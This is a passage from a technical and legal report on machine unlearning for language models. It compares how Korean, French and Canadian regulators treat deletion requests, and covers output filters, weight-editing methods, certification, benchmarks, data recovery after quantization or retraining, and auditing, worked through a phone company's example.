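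Song did not want to impose machine unlearning on everyone, arguing that retraining a large model costs too much and that nobody can fully verify that approximate unlearning has erased the data. Song thought regulators should instead judge whether a company has made enough effort, given the technology and its limits. These interview comments are not binding, but they go further than the PIPC's August 2025 guide on generative AI. According to Shin & Kim's summary, the guide recommends fine-tuning for safety, filters on inputs and outputs, a channel for reporting harmful answers, and timely responses when people exercise their rights. The summary mentions no duty to retrain a model after a deletion request.

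The CNIL announced its recommendations in February 2025 (*AI and GDPR*, 2025). The current text calls retraining the most effective response and treats filters as the alternative when retraining is disproportionate. A developer can collect requests and retrain periodically. The GDPR allows one month for a response, or up to three if requests are complex or numerous and the controller tells the person about the delay. If no retraining is due in that time, the developer can use filters until the next one. An earlier version, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), discussed retraining but not filters, so the CNIL has moved some way towards Song's approach.

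Canada's privacy laws contain no explicit right to deletion, though people can withdraw consent, and organizations may keep data only as long as they need it. Four Canadian regulators examined ChatGPT in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). OpenAI told them it could not reverse the training. It handled deletion requests by blocking the person's details in ChatGPT's answers and filtering them out of future training runs. The regulators found that people had been unable to get their data deleted from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

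The federal office nevertheless considered the complaint about individual rights conditionally resolved. OpenAI had retired both models and now masks personal details before training, which should reduce the number of people who need to make a request. The office therefore accepted blocking as one of several measures, and it expects OpenAI to keep looking for better ones. Quebec's regulator also considered the complaint conditionally resolved, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). Alberta's and British Columbia's regulators objected to the training itself, because OpenAI had not obtained, and could not obtain, valid consent for the scraped data.

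Song said that the French and Canadian regulators held similar positions. The French, Canadian and Korean regulators don't require a particular technique, but they differ on who has to justify what. A developer in France that filters and never retrains must be able to show that retraining would be disproportionate. According to Song, a Korean developer starts with a filter and retrains only if someone later decides that this is necessary.

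### Who decides what is proportionate

The controller decides first how to answer the request. If the requester complains, a data protection authority reviews that decision, and a court may then review the authority's decision. The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could cause against the cost and feasibility of the remedy. In one of its examples, a public figure asks the developer of a large language model for erasure. The developer may in principle refuse, because the model describes the person's public role correctly and retraining would be very expensive. In another, a model for insurers outputs the financial settlement of a claimant who never objected to being in the training data, and the developer must in principle offer a solution.

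The phone company's case is closer to the insurer's, because its customers are private individuals whose calls were never public.

But the CNIL's reasoning has a gap, because Article 17 does not list cost among its exceptions. The GDPR mentions disproportionate effort elsewhere, such as in the duty to tell recipients about an erasure. The CNIL addresses this by treating erasure as mainly a consequence of the right to object, where the law already requires a balance. That works for a customer who objects to lawful training, but less well if the company used her data unlawfully, for instance by training on recordings it had promised to delete after two years. The text of Article 17 contains no balancing test for her, and a company that broke the rules should not be able to use the cost of correcting the breach as a defence. The Council's draft clause on leftover sensitive data would also be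 hard to explain if the GDPR already excused every removal that took disproportionate effort.

The CNIL warns that as unlearning techniques improve, developers may have to grant deletion requests they can now refuse. The phone company should therefore keep a short, secure list of refused requests and review it before each retraining.

### How output filters work and where they fail

To set up a typical blocklist filter, the company adds the customer's name, and perhaps her phone number and address, to a list. Software checks each prompt against the list and refuses those that match. It also checks the model's answers, and if one contains a listed item, it removes the item or withholds the whole answer.

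A filter takes hours to set up and protects the customer the same day, but Staufer (2025) points out in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that such filters do not remove memorized content and may not prevent leaks either. Filters are also not part of a model's published weights, so the CNIL expects a developer that passes its model on to make sure that whoever runs it also applies the filter. After a retraining, it expects the developer to get users to switch to the updated version.

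The list is also a problem because the company has to store the name of someone who asked to be forgotten. It could replace the names with scrambled codes made with a secret key, but whoever holds the key can still check any name against the list. Outsiders might also infer that a customer asked for deletion if the system refuses to discuss her but talks freely about others. The CNIL tells developers to assess whether a blocklist makes membership inference easier in this way.

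Many people share a name, so blocking one person's name can affect others. Suppose the blocklist holds 1,000 customers' names, and four other customers on average share each name. The software would refuse to summarize the calls of up to 4,000 customers who had not requested deletion. OpenAI adds someone to its blocklist only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to them, and the Canadian regulators noted that this will often be impossible.

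Blocklists also miss rewordings. A filter for "Mia Müller" will not catch a misspelling or a request about "the customer on Mill Lane who had heart surgery". *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) describes how blocking an answer can leave a trace of the person inside the model. The methods it compares differed most clearly when prompts left out or disguised the person's usual name.

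Developers can also suppress information while the model is computing its answer. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, covers methods that alter the prompt, the model's internal state or its probabilities for the next token. One of the internal methods, *Nullify* (2026), changes no weights and uses about a tenth of the computing power of unlearning methods that do. Its developers warn that it could be used to hide public events or public figures, and they recommend that users disclose the categories of content they suppress. OpenAI has narrowed its own blocks for this reason, and can now withhold a single detail about a public figure while leaving the rest available. It has generally used the existence of a Wikipedia page to decide who is a public figure, and the Canadian regulators did not have enough evidence to say whether its process was appropriate.

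The CNIL prefers general rules to a list of people who have complained. If a system is not meant to output personal data, software can detect names and other details in every answer and replace them with codes. The phone company cannot replace every name, because a useful summary names the caller. It could instead allow a name, address or number in a summary only if it also appears in the call being summarized. This rule would protect every customer without a list and would not affect people who share a name. It would still miss an illness described in new words, and any detail that the detection software fails to recognize, as often happened with place names in Furukawa and Oprea's tests.

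### Whether blocking counts as deletion

Defenders of blocking can argue that the right to erasure exists to prevent harm, and that harm comes from disclosure. If no user can get the customer's address out of the system, she has most of what she wanted, and she gets it sooner than she would through retraining. *SoK* calls suppression the more pragmatic option because true removal often means changing every weight, which is hard to do at scale and may damage the model.

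Search engine delisting is also a precedent for filtering a model's output, though an imperfect one. Since an EU court ruling in 2014, people have been able to ask search engines to stop listing certain pages in searches for their names, and Google receives about 47,000 such requests a month, according to Staufer. The pages stay online, but the search engine removes its own index entry linking the name to the page. A filter leaves the model's own link between the name and the address in place.

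Pandya's *Delete Means Delete?* argues that organizations should not keep benefiting from someone's data after a valid deletion request, and that if difficulty alone could excuse them, technical limits would determine what the law requires. Pandya asks for "meaningful forgetting" rather than perfect forgetting. An organization would take reasonable steps to reduce the data's influence, keep it out of future training, and be open about what remains. This is a sensible proposal for Canada, which is considering a new privacy bill, but it would go beyond the GDPR, because a customer's faint influence on how the model recognizes a scam is probably not personal data.

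When a model has memorized an address, however, the wording of both laws counts against blocking it with a filter. The GDPR calls keeping data while limiting its use "restriction" and treats it as a separate remedy from erasure. Someone whose data a controller used unlawfully may choose restriction instead of erasure, but a company that offers only a filter makes that choice for her. In South Korea, a filter fits poorly with the duty in Article 36 to make deleted data unrecoverable, since switching the filter off brings the address back. Song's approach may be realistic, but it would help if the PIPC explained how it fits with that article.

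Blocking is therefore a reasonable emergency measure, and sometimes the only one temporarily available. It doesn't delete the data, so a company that has blocked a customer's details should not tell her it has deleted them. Fine-tuning the model, the second step in Song's order, does change the weights, but it may only suppress the memorized data without removing it.

### The phone company's 1,000 requests

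Suppose the company honours every request without disputing the grounds, and retrains the model each January. Of the 1,000 customers who ask for deletion in a year, 50 joined after the last training run. Tests show that the model has memorized personal details of 10 of the other 950.

| Step | Question | If yes | If no | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find | Are the customer's calls in the training set? | Go to step 2 | Delete her other data, then go to step 6 | 1,000 |
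| 2. Delete | Does the company need a recording for an open dispute? | Lock it and use it only for the dispute | Delete it, along with duplicates and backups | 950 |
| 3. Test | Does the model rank her real details far above invented ones of the same kind? | Go to step 4 | Go to step 6 | 950 |
| 4. Filter | Do the general rules already block these details? | Record the test result | Add a specific block the same day | 10 |
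| 5. Retrain | Can she safely wait until January? | Leave her calls out of that run | Retrain early or withdraw the model | 10 |
| 6. Reply | Has the company finished within a month? | Tell her what it did | Tell her why not, and give a date within the next two months | 1,000 |

Steps 2 and 3 overlap, because the company needs the transcripts to test the model for their contents. It should remove them from the training set at once, keep a sealed copy for the test, and destroy it as soon as the test is done. The delay can be short, because at the speed Carlini and colleagues estimated, one graphics chip would need less than four hours to check all 3,800 calls.

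The company has to decide how long the 10 customers whose details the model memorized can wait for removal. A request that arrives in February would wait eleven months for the January run, well past the GDPR's three-month limit. To meet that limit for every request, the company would have to start a run about every two months, which leaves a month for training and testing. At €300,000 a run, that costs €1.8 million a year instead of €300,000, or an extra €150,000 for each of the 10 customers. A regulator might accept a filter until January for an old address that the general rules reliably block.

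The company should not accept a delay for a customer who has moved to escape a violent partner if the model can output her new address. One early retraining run costs €300,000, and the company can switch off the summaries in the meantime. The table's question about safety is meant for cases like hers, and a person should answer it.

Most of the replies will go to the 940 customers whose test found nothing. The CNIL recommends that companies explain whether they interpreted a request as covering the training data, the model or both. If a company cannot rule out memorization, it should say so. The phone company might write: "We deleted your four recordings and their transcripts on 3 March. Our tests did not find your details in the model, but no test can prove that they aren't there. We will leave your calls out of the version we train in January." If the company refuses any part of a request,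 it must give its reasons and tell the customer that she can complain to the regulator or go to court.

### Requests from people the company does not know

The phone company can do this because each customer has an account, and a code links the account to the transcripts and to every model trained on them. A developer that scraped its data from the web has no such link. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it has no index for finding one person in its training data, and that each search needs specially built software. If OpenAI cannot verify that a record belongs to the requester, for example because the name is common, it says only whether the name appears. The CNIL suggests that developers that scrape the web ask requesters for the addresses of the pages concerned and index their data by web address.

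The phone company has the same difficulty with a neighbour whom a customer mentioned once. If its software has indexed the people mentioned in calls, the company can look her up. Otherwise it can search for her name, or test the model with a method like Staufer's, which doesn't need the training data. The tester takes a statement such as "Jane's profession is biologist" and measures how much more probability the model assigns to it than to the same statement about "this person". After correcting for similar names, the tester compares the result with scores for other professions. If the true profession ranks first, the model has probably learned the link between Jane and her profession. Staufer ran the test for 200 people on 15 models and found that larger models had learned more, and that the models had learned more about people with a larger presence on the web.

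The test only works if the tester already knows the true answer, so the neighbour would have to give the phone company her address to find out whether the model contains it.

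## Removing data from model weights and checking the result

The phone company's model has memorized details of 10 customers who asked for deletion, and a new training run costs €300,000. The company could instead adjust the model's existing weights, which Song recommends trying after a filter and before retraining. The training data the company wants to remove is called the forget set, and the training data it wants to keep is called the retain set. Each of the 10 customers made four calls, so the forget set has 40 calls.

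Engineers can quickly adjust a model's weights to try to remove customers' details. It is harder to tell whether the adjustment has removed the details or only made them more difficult to extract.

### The standard is a model that never saw the data

Training usually starts from random weights and shuffles the calls, so two runs on the same data give two different models. An unlearning procedure is therefore called exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining on the retain set would. Retraining from scratch meets this standard automatically, and so does sharding.

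Approximate methods can aim for a looser version, which He, Yang and Chang (2025), in *Beyond Uniform Deletion*, define as follows. A procedure achieves (ε, δ)-certified unlearning if, for every forget set and every set T of possible models,

P[unlearned model is in T] ≤ e^ε × P[retrained model is in T] + δ

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

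Suppose T contains every model that ranks a customer's real address first among 1,000 plausible ones. Retraining without her calls would produce such a model by luck in about 1 of every 1,000 runs. With ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, unlearning may produce one in at most about 1.65 of every 1,000 runs.

The inequality resembles the one for differential privacy, but it covers only the forget set, so a certified model may still output the address of anyone who didn't ask for deletion.

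The standard is also narrower than the legal right, because it concerns records, while a customer's right concerns information about her. A model retrained without her four calls may still output her street name because a neighbour mentioned it in his own call.

### Which models can have a certificate

Certificates are available mainly for models whose error has a single lowest point, like the bottom of a bowl. The technical term for this shape is strongly convex. Linear regression and logistic regression can have it. An engineer who knows where the bottom was can calculate how far it moves when some data leaves, usually with a one-step Newton update. He and colleagues write it as

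w_new = w_old + m/(n − m) × H⁻¹ × g

Here n is the number of training records, m is the number removed, g is the average slope of the error on the removed records, and H is the curvature of the error on the remaining records, meaning how quickly its slope changes.

The earlier example of four calls lasting 2, 4, 6 and 12 minutes gives a quick check of the update. The single weight is their average, 6. If the error on a call is half the squared difference between its length and the weight, the slope for the longest call is 6 − 12 = −6. The curvature is 1 for each call, so it totals 3 for the three calls that remain after the longest is removed. The update gives 6 + 1/3 × (−6) = 4, which is exactly the average of those three.

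In logistic regression the loss curve is not a perfect parabola, so the update only brings the weights close to their retrained values. The engineer calculates an upper limit on the remaining gap and adds enough random noise to hide it. The phone company could get a certificate this way for a logistic regression that scores calls on 20 facts, such as the hour and the number of failed passwords.

The error of its language model, by contrast, has many low points, and H would be a table with a billion rows and a billion columns, which would take up 2 million terabytes at two bytes per entry. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) loosens the requirements by extending certificates to errors that aren't bowl-shaped. Mu and Klabjan (2024) also prove a certificate for such errors in *Rewind-to-Delete*. Their procedure goes back to weights saved earlier in training and continues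 training on the retain set alone.

These advances don't yet give the phone company a usable certificate. *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) reports needing 2 to 10 per cent of the computation of comparable methods, but it assumes strong convexity. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) identifies the main remaining challenge as checking whether its assumptions hold for transformers, the networks behind language models. In 2026 *SoK* still judged that certificates built on convexity scale poorly to deep networks.

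Regulators should check what an unlearning guarantee covers, because it may concern accuracy and not privacy. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) proves that its estimate for least-squares models is about as accurate as any could be with the same limited data. The method is meant to correct the bias that bad records cause. It doesn't require the result to be independent of the deleted data, so the proof doesn't certify privacy.

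### Adjusting the weights of a language model

Most approximate methods for language models continue training with a new loss, the quantity that the training program tries to make small:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The number λ sets how much weight the program gives to preserving the rest of the model.

**Gradient ascent** is the simplest choice of forget loss. Let p be the probability that the model gives to a passage in the forget set. Ordinary training makes p larger, and gradient ascent makes it smaller by using

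forget loss = average of log p

This loss has no lowest value. Cutting p from 10 per cent to 1 per cent lowers it by 2.3, and so does cutting p from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, so the program can keep lowering it by changing the weights further. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) found that gradient ascent on its own soon drove the model's usefulness to zero. The phone company's model would stop revealing the 10 addresses because it had stopped producing sensible text.

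**Negative preference optimization** (NPO), which that paper introduced, slows down as it succeeds. It compares p with the probability p₀ that the original model gave to the same passage:

forget loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

For each passage, NPO's gradient is the gradient used in gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is p/p₀. At the start, r and the multiplier are both 1. Once a passage has become 100 times less probable, the multiplier is 3 per cent if β is 0.9 but still 77 per cent if β is 0.1. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses 0.9 and notes that NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) use 0.1 in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*. Two reports of "NPO" may therefore describe quite different treatments, so a company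 should record its β.

Another option is to train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the data being removed. According to *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025), the loss used for this is bounded, but the model may start giving the same answer to questions about data it should have kept.

The retain loss limits the damage either by continuing normal training on the retain set or by penalizing the model for drifting from the original model's predictions on that set. Neither method protects the model fully. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed a set of BBC news articles from a model and asked it questions about the articles it should have kept. The original model scored 55.2. After gradient ascent, the score was 0 without a retain loss and 23.1 with the drift penalty. After NPO with continued training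 on the retain set, it was 38.6.

**Changing internal representations** works on an earlier stage of the calculation. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, the representation, and passes it on to the next layer. Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Erase at the Core*, add a loss at several layers of an image classifier:

forget loss = −(1/τ) × average of (z_f · z_r)

Here z_f is the representation of an image in the forget set, z_r is the representation of an image in the retain set, and τ is a scaling constant. The product is large when z_f and z_r point in the same direction, so the program moves the representations of forgotten images among those of retained images until the network no longer separates the two groups. A second loss preserves accuracy on the retain set.

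Lee and colleagues designed their approach because many removal methods change little except the network's final layer. They removed 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories from a model. After removal with an earlier method, DELETE, the model recognized only 1.6 per cent of the forgotten images, but a measure of the information left in its inner layers was 0.726, where 0 matches a model retrained without those categories and 1 matches the original. With their own method, the measure was 0.051, and the model's accuracy on new images from the kept categories was 73.8 per cent, compared with 77.6 per cent for a retrained model.

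They also measured how similar each model's representations were to the original model's, on a scale where 100 means identical. The retrained model scored 86 and theirs scored 39. They treat a lower score as better, but the goal is to resemble the retrained model, so by this measure their method changed the model too much.

### How researchers score success

TOFU and MUSE are two of the most widely used tests of data removal. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) describes TOFU as a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on the full set, then try to remove the data on 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can know about them only from that training. MUSE uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Zhang and colleagues' version measures whether the model continues removed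 passages word for word, whether it answers questions about them, whether a membership test can still identify them as training data, and whether the model still knows the material it should have kept.

After removal, a model should score about the same on questions about the removed material as a model that never saw it, rather than zero. Zhang and colleagues' original news model scored 63.9 on questions about the removed articles, and a model retrained without them still scored 33.1, because some answers can be guessed.

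MUSE's membership score makes the same comparison. It is the relative difference, as a percentage, between the results of a membership test on the unlearned model and on a retrained one, so the ideal is 0. The original news model scored −99.8. After NPO with continued training on the retain set, the score was 107.2, which suggests that the model did so badly on the removed articles that they stood out. Similarly, if the phone company's model ranked a customer's real address last among 1,000 candidates, an attacker could find it by reading the list from the bottom.

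The tests also vary in quality. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with the information in TOFU's forget set and 30 without it, then checked whether common scores could tell them apart. In pairs with one model of each kind, a score based on word overlap with the right answer ranked the model that had the information higher only 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) runs similar checks for models that handle images as well as text.

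The phone company can build a more relevant test by planting 200 codes and unlearning half of them with the method it plans to use. The ranks of the unlearned codes should be spread evenly among all possible codes. If they cluster near the top, the method has left the codes in the weights. If they cluster near the bottom, it has suppressed them so much that they stand out.

### Compressing the weights can bring the data back

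Companies often round a model's weights to save memory, a step called quantization. The billion weights in the phone company's model take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each and half a gigabyte at 4 bits. At 4 bits, a weight can have only 16 different values.

Zhang and colleagues explain the danger with an example in which the largest weight is 200. At 4 bits the permitted values are 25 apart, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. If unlearning has moved a weight from 3 to 4, compression erases the difference. At 8 bits the values are about 1.6 apart, so 3 and 4 round to different values. Unlearning methods usually make very small changes to protect the rest of the model, and rounding removes changes of this kind.

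The table gives some of their scores for the BBC news articles, before and after compression to 4 bits.

| Model | Copying removed articles | Questions on removed articles | Questions on kept articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting | 14.1 → 33.8 | 27.1 → 50.9 | 23.1 → 45.8 |
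| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 38.6 → 48.2 |

After compression, both unlearned models scored almost the same as the compressed original. Across the methods with a retain loss, the models kept 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget before compression and 83 per cent after it. Compression to 8 bits, however, made little difference.

Later work has not consistently confirmed this result. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 13 to 54 per cent on the news articles, but its scores for the older methods are identical to Zhang and colleagues', so it is not an independent replication. Abitante and colleagues reran the methods. They too describe compression as undoing unlearning, but most of their scores don't support this. On the Harry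 Potter novels, gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting scored 0 for copying both before and after 4-bit compression, where Zhang and colleagues had found 13.0 and 75.6. Compression mainly reduced usefulness, from 62.1 to 44.1. On the news articles, the same method had removed so little that compression could restore little.

Dorna and colleagues, using TOFU and a smaller model, found no clear tendency for forgotten answers to return after compression. Whether they return therefore depends on the method and its settings. A company can't assume that its model is unaffected, but it can test for this cheaply.

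Several newer methods withstand compression better. *KUDA* (2026), which changes internal representations, kept its effect at both 8 and 4 bits. With *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the score on questions about the removed news articles rose by 9.4 points after compression, but only to 28.8. Some repairs made models much worse in other ways, though. Wang and colleagues lowered one compressed NPO model's score on removed articles from 53.7 to 29.3, but its score on kept articles also fell, from 48.8 to 31.6. When Zhang and colleagues made larger changes to selected parts of the network, in one case the model's score on a test of truthful answers dropped from 35.1 to 0.2.

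The phone company should test the exact compressed file it will use. If it publishes the weights, it should also test the common compressed formats, because anyone who downloads the weights can round them.

### Further training can bring it back too

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether information had been removed from a model or only hidden. They tried to remove a set of facts, then retrained the model on some of them and asked about the others, which could not be worked out from the retraining facts. The model recovered 88 per cent of its original accuracy on those other facts, which it could not have done if they had been removed.

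An attacker may be able to reverse unlearning without the removed data. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated text almost completely restored performance after two unlearning methods. A company may therefore undo its own unlearning when it updates its model, for example if the phone company unlearns 40 calls in March and trains the same weights on new calls in April.

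Recent methods are stronger, but further training can still weaken their effect. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a method that left a model answering only 3 per cent of the forgotten questions correctly, even after further training on unrelated data or on the retain set. In a harder test, the researchers retrained the model on some of the forgotten topics and asked about three others. It answered 5 per cent correctly after 200 training steps and 15 per cent after 1,000. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026) still described current methods as easy to reverse and proposed a more resistant one. *BLADE* (2026) scored a combined 0.970 on a small TOFU task, where the next best method scored 0.828 and NPO 0.640, but the paper reports that it too performed worse when the model was trained on the forget set again.

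Any model can learn a fact if someone teaches it, so a relearning test has to check whether the unlearned model learns it faster than a model retrained without the data. Dorna and colleagues found that many unlearned models did. On a scale where 1 is ideal, their word-overlap score scored 0.48 for withstanding relearning and 0.93 for withstanding compression. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that its own method slowed relearning more than gradient ascent or NPO did but still fell short of a retrained model.

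Deeb and Roger caution that removal methods may look more robust on facts that researchers added in a late, separate round of training, as in the TOFU benchmark, than on facts the model learned in its main training. TOFU is a fairly good match for the phone company if it fine-tunes a public model on calls. For a developer that scraped names and addresses from the web for its main training run, TOFU probably makes removal look more robust than it is.

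Training a new model to imitate the unlearned one may help. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) starts with random weights and trains them to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs, so the old weights, and any information still hidden in them, never enter the new model. In the paper's experiments, the new model needed as many training steps as the original. The phone company would do better to use that computation for exact retraining.

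### Changed inputs can reveal what is left

Unlearning may also work only for the exact wording engineers used. When Doshi and Stickland rephrased questions in simple ways, or put five example questions in front of them, accuracy on supposedly forgotten material rose more than tenfold in some cases. The phone company should therefore ask the model for a customer's address in many ways, including with questions that identify her by her employer or illness.

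Unlearning images has a similar weakness, which matters because much of the data for South Korea's exception will be video. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) made a model unlearn photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, then altered the photographs so slightly that a person would barely notice. For more than 7 per cent of the forgotten photographs, the unlearned model still recognized altered versions that a retrained model got wrong. They call this residual knowledge and propose a further round of training that reduces it.

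Hsu and colleagues also prove that some disagreement between an unlearned and a retrained model is unavoidable when inputs have many dimensions, even if the unlearning has a certificate with small ε and δ. The proof assumes that the two models disagree on at least half of all possible inputs. This assumption is less extreme than it sounds because most possible inputs look like random noise, but the proof doesn't show how often the models would disagree about real photographs.

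Until the January run, the phone company can use approximate unlearning for the 10 customers as a backup to the filter. This may help if a thief copies the weights. If unlearning makes the fraud summaries noticeably worse for everyone else, the company should skip it and retrain sooner.

### Keeping data in order to delete it

Gradient ascent and NPO train on the forget set, so the company needs the calls it has a duty to erase. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* that companies often collect deletion requests for months and process them together. During that time, the customer's data could leak from either the stored files or the model.

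RELOAD lets the company delete the files immediately. At the end of training, the company saves the total slope of the error over all the data. To remove someone's data later, it computes the total slope over the remaining data and subtracts that from the saved total. In the example of the four calls, the slopes at a weight of 6 are 4, 2, 0 and −6, which add up to 0. After the company deletes the longest call, the other three slopes add up to 6. Subtracting 6 from the saved total of 0 gives −6, the slope for the deleted call. Adding a third of that slope to the weight moves it from 6 to 4.

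RELOAD then resets the weights that seem to hold the most about the forget set and briefly trains the model on the retain set. On a language model with 7 billion weights, it unlearned an invented TOFU author in under 8 minutes using less than 0.025 per cent of the retain set. For the phone company, that proportion would be fewer than 500 calls.

The saved total can still reveal deleted data. In the example, anyone who has it and the three remaining calls can work out that the deleted call lasted 12 minutes. Newatia and colleagues cite evidence that reconstructing records from the summed slopes of a large model is difficult, but they don't claim it is impossible. Because South Korea requires deleted data to be unrecoverable, the company should try to reconstruct a planted record from the saved slopes before relying on them.

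RELOAD also needs some of the retain set, so a company that has destroyed all its transcripts can't use it. For most controllers, a short, fixed schedule is simpler. The phone company could seal the 40 calls, unlearn them and test the result within two weeks, and then destroy the calls. If someone doubts the result later, the customer can supply her own address for a new test.

### Removing one person can expose another

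Even perfect retraining can harm people who did not request deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a median. Suppose a company publishes the median length of five calls lasting 2, 4, 6, 12 and 20 minutes, which is 6. Alice, who made the 12-minute call, asks for deletion. If the company then publishes the lower of the two middle values of the remaining four calls, the new median is 4. Alice now knows the length of someone else's call, which she could not have learned without deleting her own.

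A median reveals somebody's exact value even before any deletion, so this example alone might not be worrying. The paper's stronger result concerns tasks that a company could perform once while protecting everybody. For example, an attacker could use fake accounts to add 300 copies of every customer code to a company's list of fraud victims' codes. The company counts the copies of each code and publishes only how many codes have a count that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Each victim's code appears 301 times and every other code 300 times, so the published number is 0. The attacker then deletes two copies of one code. If it belongs to a victim, 299 copies remain, the remainder is 2, and the published number rises to 1. Otherwise, 298 copies remain and the published number stays at 0.

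Adding a little random noise to each published number hides a single answer, but someone who repeats the attack for many groups of codes can still reconstruct most of the list. In a refined version, the attacker needs to control only a few records. Any procedure that faithfully imitates retraining is vulnerable to the attack.

The counting task is artificial, and the attacker must see a new result after each deletion. Experiments on ordinary models suggest a milder form of the same problem. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) shows that someone who can query a model before and after a deletion can better tell whose data remains in the training set. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested five unlearning methods and found the remaining records easier to identify after unlearning, even with an attack that used only one version of the model. An attack that compared both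 versions was up to 12 per cent more accurate.

The updated model may also reveal which data was removed. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that could identify the removed category of images without access to the original model. In a face-recognition system where each category is one person, such an attack would reveal who asked for deletion.

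The phone company can reduce these risks by withdrawing the old version as soon as the new one is ready and by giving outside users a fraud alert instead of exact probabilities. It can also process several requests together, which makes it harder to link a change to one person but means holding the data for longer. Cohen and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which someone who watches a series of deletions learns nothing about the remaining people beyond what the first result and the deleted records already reveal. A published sum can meet this definition, but nobody has shown that a large language model can.

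### Why the weights cannot prove deletion

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model's weights can't prove to a regulator that the company retrained without a customer's calls, because different data can lead to the same weights. In the model that stores an average call length, a batch containing calls of 4 and 8 minutes produces the same update as a batch containing calls of 5 and 7. A dishonest company could keep its old model and write a false training log in which other calls replace the customer's. Thudi and colleagues found such substitutes for standard models and datasets, up to a small error at each step. They conclude that an auditor can check only whether the company followed a suitable procedure.

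*The Measure of Deception* (2025) offers a partial rebuttal. Substitute batches exist, but they are extremely rare under realistic conditions, so a forger would have to use unusual data points. An auditor who checks the data as well as the arithmetic might notice them.

The argument also matters less for memorized details than for data that only slightly influenced the weights. If a model outputs a customer's ten-digit phone number, no plausible set of other people's calls would have produced its weights. An extraction test can therefore prove that the company failed to delete the number, but not that it succeeded.

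According to *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025), if a test only compares a model's outputs with those of a retrained model, a company can pass by producing similar outputs without deleting any data. The paper proposes checking instead whether the outputs reveal which records were in the training data. An auditor can do this without a retrained model.

A company could also cheat by showing the auditor a model with the data removed while still serving customers with the old one, as *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) describes. The auditor can guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint of the approved weights file and checking it against the file in use, on a date the company doesn't choose.

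In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022) describe a system in which the company supplies a cryptographic proof that it ran the unlearning procedure correctly and that the customer's record is not in the new training set. They built it for linear regression, logistic regression and neural networks. The proof covers only that specific record, so a near-copy could remain in the data without invalidating the proof.

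An auditor of the phone company would probably use the company's ordinary training records and saved copies of the weights, and rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of training. Sharding reduces the computation, because the auditor can rerun a single shard. Either way, the auditor needs the training data, so the regulator should arrange the check before the company's duty to destroy the transcripts takes effect.

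### What a controller can truthfully say

Whatever method it uses, the controller should name the version of the model, give the date, and say what happened to older copies and backups of the weights. The table lists what else the controller can tell a regulator.

| What the controller did | What it can truthfully say | Evidence to keep | What it should not say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the files only | "We erased the recordings and transcripts. The model that learned from them is unchanged." | Deletion log; extraction tests from before the deletion | That it has removed the person from its systems |
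| Added an output filter | "The system blocks these details. They may still be in the weights." | Filter tests, including rewordings | That it has deleted the details |
| Adjusted the weights by gradient ascent, NPO or changed representations | "We changed the weights to suppress these details. In the attached tests, the model revealed no more than one trained without them." | Method and settings; results for the compressed model, after further training and with reworded prompts; the comparison model's results | That the result equals retraining, or that no trace remains |
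| Ran a certified update on a simple model | "For these records, our procedure stays within the stated ε and δ of retraining." | The proof, its assumptions, and checks that the model meets them | That the certificate covers other customers, or another model |
| Retrained the affected shards | "We retrained every part of the model that used these records." | Shard assignments made before training; data lists; saved weights | That this covers a later step which mixed the shards, such as distillation |
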